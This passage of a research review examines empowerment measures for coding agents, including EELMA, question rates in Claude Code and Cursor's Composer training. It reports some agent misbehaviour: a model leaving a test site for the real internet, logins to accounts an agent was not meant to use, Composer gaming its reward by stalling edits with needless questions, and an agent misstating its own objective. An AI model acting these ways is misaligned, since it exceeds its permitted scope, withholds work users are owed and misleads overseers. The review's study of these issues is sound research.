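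One obstacle is that finished programs, used as training data, show what somebody typed but not which commands they ran or when they stopped to check the result. Session logs would be more useful. A developer could cut a log at a point where the agent had stopped, and have a language model predict the user's next message. If the user was almost certain to ask the agent to run the tests, the training example would have the agent run them. If the message was hard to predict, the example would end where the agent had stopped. Baumann and colleagues collected logs containing more than 229,000 user messages. In about 13% of these, the user asks for operations in Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, and many of those requests are probably routine.

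The likelihood of the exact words would be a poor guide, though, because a user who is certain to ask for the tests can phrase the request in many ways, just as a programmer can choose among many names for a list. The agent's steps have the same problem. It can open five files in 120 orders, so the order alone can carry almost 7 bits of information that the user doesn't care about. An estimator for agents would have to group messages that ask for the same thing, and probably count only the actions that change something.

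An agent may need permission even for a predictable action. A programmer who nearly always publishes a new version after the tests pass may still want to publish it themselves, in case this release is an exception.

A developer can also put empowerment in an agent's instructions instead of its training. One user of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 described such an attempt in an online forum comment. The instructions gave the agent the sole purpose of increasing, but not maximizing, long-term human power, which they defined with equations much like those of Heitzig and Potham. The agent explained its purpose well in hundreds of posts on a social network for bots, then asked for an account on X so that it could reach humans. But it often told people that it was trying to maximize human empowerment, and the user was not convinced that it acted on its purpose. This is one person's account with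 no comparison, but it suggests that an agent's ability to discuss an objective is weak evidence that the agent follows it.

### Measuring an agent's influence with EELMA

Before anyone can train an agent to increase a user's effective empowerment over many steps, they need a way to estimate it from text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed one for the agent's own empowerment. Their method, EELMA, has four steps:

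1. Record an agent working on many tasks. Each moment in the recording consists of the text the agent saw and the action it took.
2. Pair each moment with the text that the agent saw a random number of steps later.
3. Use a pretrained language model to turn all these texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. Estimate how much the agent's action reveals about the later text, by subtracting a contrastive score that leaves the action out from one that includes it. Average the result over all the moments.

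The estimate closely follows the one that Myers and colleagues used in Overcooked. The main addition is that it converts text into vectors to handle different wordings of the same state. The same position in a game can be described as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2", and a program that only counts states would treat these as two different positions.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. These games are small enough for the researchers to calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. When the researchers reworded the games' descriptions, estimates made by counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for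 EELMA.

The next test used WebArena, a set of realistic websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. In three of its four areas, models with higher estimated empowerment also tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping area showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficult part was reasoning about prices. Across all four areas, the correlation was only 0.39, and the comparison covered just four models.

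Some of the exceptions came from influence that had nothing to do with the task. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, one model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it did badly at the tasks. A similar problem arose on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests. On airline requests, empowerment and reward both increased with size across three related models. On retail requests, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment. They made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

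EELMA can also estimate the influence of particular actions. Song and colleagues changed the shop-administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. One version of GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. Nobody had labelled logging in as important, so this is a promising way to find pivotal actions automatically. Most of the evidence comes from passwords, since the difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant. The estimates are also imprecise, because the average for invalid details is negative and the true value can't be below zero.

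### From the agent's influence to the user's

EELMA measures how much an agent's actions affect the future, and a higher score is not necessarily better for the user. An agent that logs in to an account it was not supposed to use would get a higher score. Song and colleagues propose the measure for evaluating agents and detecting such events, not as a training objective. Training an agent to increase its score would bring back the power-seeking that Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid.

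To measure the user's influence, a researcher would have to use the user's actions (messages, approvals, interruptions and manual edits) in place of the agent's. Both scores would use the state of the project and what the agent had just done, but only one would also use the user's action. The later state should be that of the project, not the conversation, because otherwise a user would seem influential whenever the agent repeated the request.

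Such data is harder to get. An agent can play a text game hundreds of times overnight, whereas the median session in Tang and colleagues' data has three to five user messages, depending on the tool. Users would also adapt to the agent, so estimates of their influence based on one agent's logs may not hold for another agent.

The measure would also have to account for timing. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to want averages or a ranking. One agent asks which the teacher wants, then builds it. Another always builds the averages first, and half the time the teacher tells it to replace them with a ranking. In both cases the teacher's reply carries 1 bit about the finished program, but the second teacher has to read a first version that may be wrong. If the second reply comes 10 steps later and the discount is γ = 0.9 per step, it counts for 0.35 bits. Without a discount, an agent that needed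 constant correction could look as empowering as one that asked at the right time.

Ji and colleagues suggest another approach that could suit longer tasks. They train an agent to reach states from which it can carry out many different skills. An agent trained this way built a house in the survival game Crafter without being rewarded for it. For a coding assistant, the skills would have to be the user's, such as the features the user could add to the project from its current state. Nobody has yet tried this with a language model and a human user.

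### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Agents already ask questions, but estimates of how often vary widely. The table gives two sets of figures for Claude Code. The second comes from a February 2026 study by Anthropic, as reported by the software company Cosmic.

| Sessions | Turns in which the agent asks | Turns in which the user interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by open-source programmers | 3.0% to 3.2% | 3.5% to 5.2% |
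| Anthropic's study, most complex goals only | 16.4% | 7.1% |

Task difficulty must explain part of the difference. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. But Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how much lower their figure was, and the two groups of users may also have differed.

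The 3% figure looks low given that, in the same sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. More questions would have prevented only some of this. In Tang and colleagues' data, the agent misread an incomplete request in about 12% of all episodes. Some developers complained instead that the agent kept asking for confirmation after they had told it to stop.

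When Claude Code pauses, it is often to ask about a decision that people usually make themselves, which is encouraging. Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that 35% of its pauses in the February study were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A language model judged who made the decisions, and users may have wanted a different division.

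According to Darwin, Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain. An agent can therefore learn to stop for some of the user's decisions without an empowerment objective. To justify the extra work of adding one, supporters of empowerment would have to show that their agents choose better places to stop.

### How Composer learned to avoid risky edits

A high rate of questions can also be a sign that training has gone wrong. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described extending the live training of Cursor Tab to Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor editor. Cursor checks each update against a set of tests and can release a new version every five hours. In a comparison among users, the newly trained agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

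Part of Composer's reward fell when it made a bad edit, but Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor wants the agent to ask about ambiguous requests, but with a well-designed reward, the benefit of asking would disappear once the request was clear enough. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their formula prevented this. They noticed the decline in edits through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilized the agent's behaviour.

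Composer stopped before consequential edits and asked what to do. It did this because editing could lower its reward, whether or not the user had anything left to decide. An agent trained to leave decisions to the user would have looked much the same, so a developer can't judge an agent by how often it asks. A better test would check whether different answers lead to different programs, and whether users care about the difference.

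An empowerment reward could go wrong in a similar way, by teaching the agent to ask open-ended questions about details. As with code completion, training the agent to imitate recorded work would be safer.

Longer tasks will also change the feedback. Jackson and colleagues usually receive a user's reaction within an hour of an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background for hours, which would make reactions rarer but more informative, since the user would judge a complete result. But a single reaction to a result that took 100 actions doesn't show which action was the mistake. The teacher who rejects the finished web page may have liked everything except the decision to use averages.

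Whether code remains in a project is also an unreliable sign of its quality. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, and 56% where they wrote some themselves. Yet an automatic security checker found about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the first group. The tasks may have differed, but users may also have kept more code because they examined it less.

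### Finding the control points

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on coding agents has concentrated on agents working alone and neglected the people who use them. One quality it asks for is steerability, an agent's ability to offer the user control during a task and respond to the user's direction. A steerable agent divides its work at control points, where the work could continue in different ways, involves a trade-off or requires a commitment. It handles the details between those points by itself.

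They propose two ways to measure this. In one, a user intervenes at a control point, and the researchers compare what the agent does next with what the user intended. In the other, they compare the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. Both can be used to grade an agent, but neither identifies the control points for it. Wang and colleagues write that the field lacks principled ways to find them, which leaves users to choose between full autonomy and constant supervision.

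Empower's likelihood threshold is a candidate for such a method because it gives a definite rule for when to stop. Researchers could test it against the experts' control points, just as they could against choices that programmers mark in their own code. They could test EELMA's estimates for individual actions the same way, once those estimates measured the user's influence.

People don't always want to be present at a control point, however. For *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed the work after the agent had finished, while others followed the steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. When an agent went wrong, the users could let it continue, which could spread the error, or start again, which threw away good work. They disliked both options and wanted to go back to one step and change it. Yan and colleagues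 built VibeTrace, a tool that displays an agent's steps and lets the user start a new branch from any of them.

An agent has less reason to stop and ask when its work can be undone. Suppose it has to choose between averages and a ranking while the teacher is away, and an hour of work remains after that choice. If the agent stops, the teacher has to wait an hour after returning. If it saves a copy of the project, picks the option that is 80% likely and carries on, the average wait is 12 minutes. Even choosing by coin toss would reduce the average wait to 30 minutes. The agent can then report the choice and offer to redo the work. A likelihood threshold for agents should therefore depend on how easily the user can undo a step. It could be loose for edits in a saved copy and very strict for emailing the results to parents.

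### When the user has not decided yet

Other researchers train agents to ask questions, using simulated users and rewards for completing the task. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this training is unstable, partly because language models are unreliable as simulated users. They may reveal information that the agent was supposed to ask for, or change their requirements. Their method uses a second agent to watch the training and repair the simulated user, the test environment and the rewards as problems appear. The second agent also mixes in a simpler user that follows fixed rules about what to reveal. On ColBench, a test of collaboration with simulated users, EAU raised the number of successfully completed tasks by up to 36.7% over the best earlier method. The study's benchmarks used simulated users, so the improvement may not carry over fully to people.

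This approach is more developed than empowerment training for agents, but it requires the simulated user to have a goal from the start. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that real people often begin with a vague idea and work out what they want as they go. A question about a preference the user hasn't formed yet may get a careless answer. The paper reports informal tests on a few examples. Given realistic requests for writing, teaching and advice, the CollabLLM assistant often produced a polished result before the user had thought through the important decisions. Another assistant, trained to ask questions, tended to ask generic ones that delayed useful help.

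Jo and colleagues suggest that the assistant estimate how far along the user is, leave the direction to the user in the early stages and do more of the work later. An empowerment objective suits this view better than goal inference does, because it doesn't assume that the user already has a goal. It also gives the agent a reason to stop even when its work is easy to undo. Jo and colleagues warn that a first version can anchor people and stop them considering alternatives. A teacher who returns to a finished page of averages may accept it, even though they would have chosen a ranking if the agent had waited.
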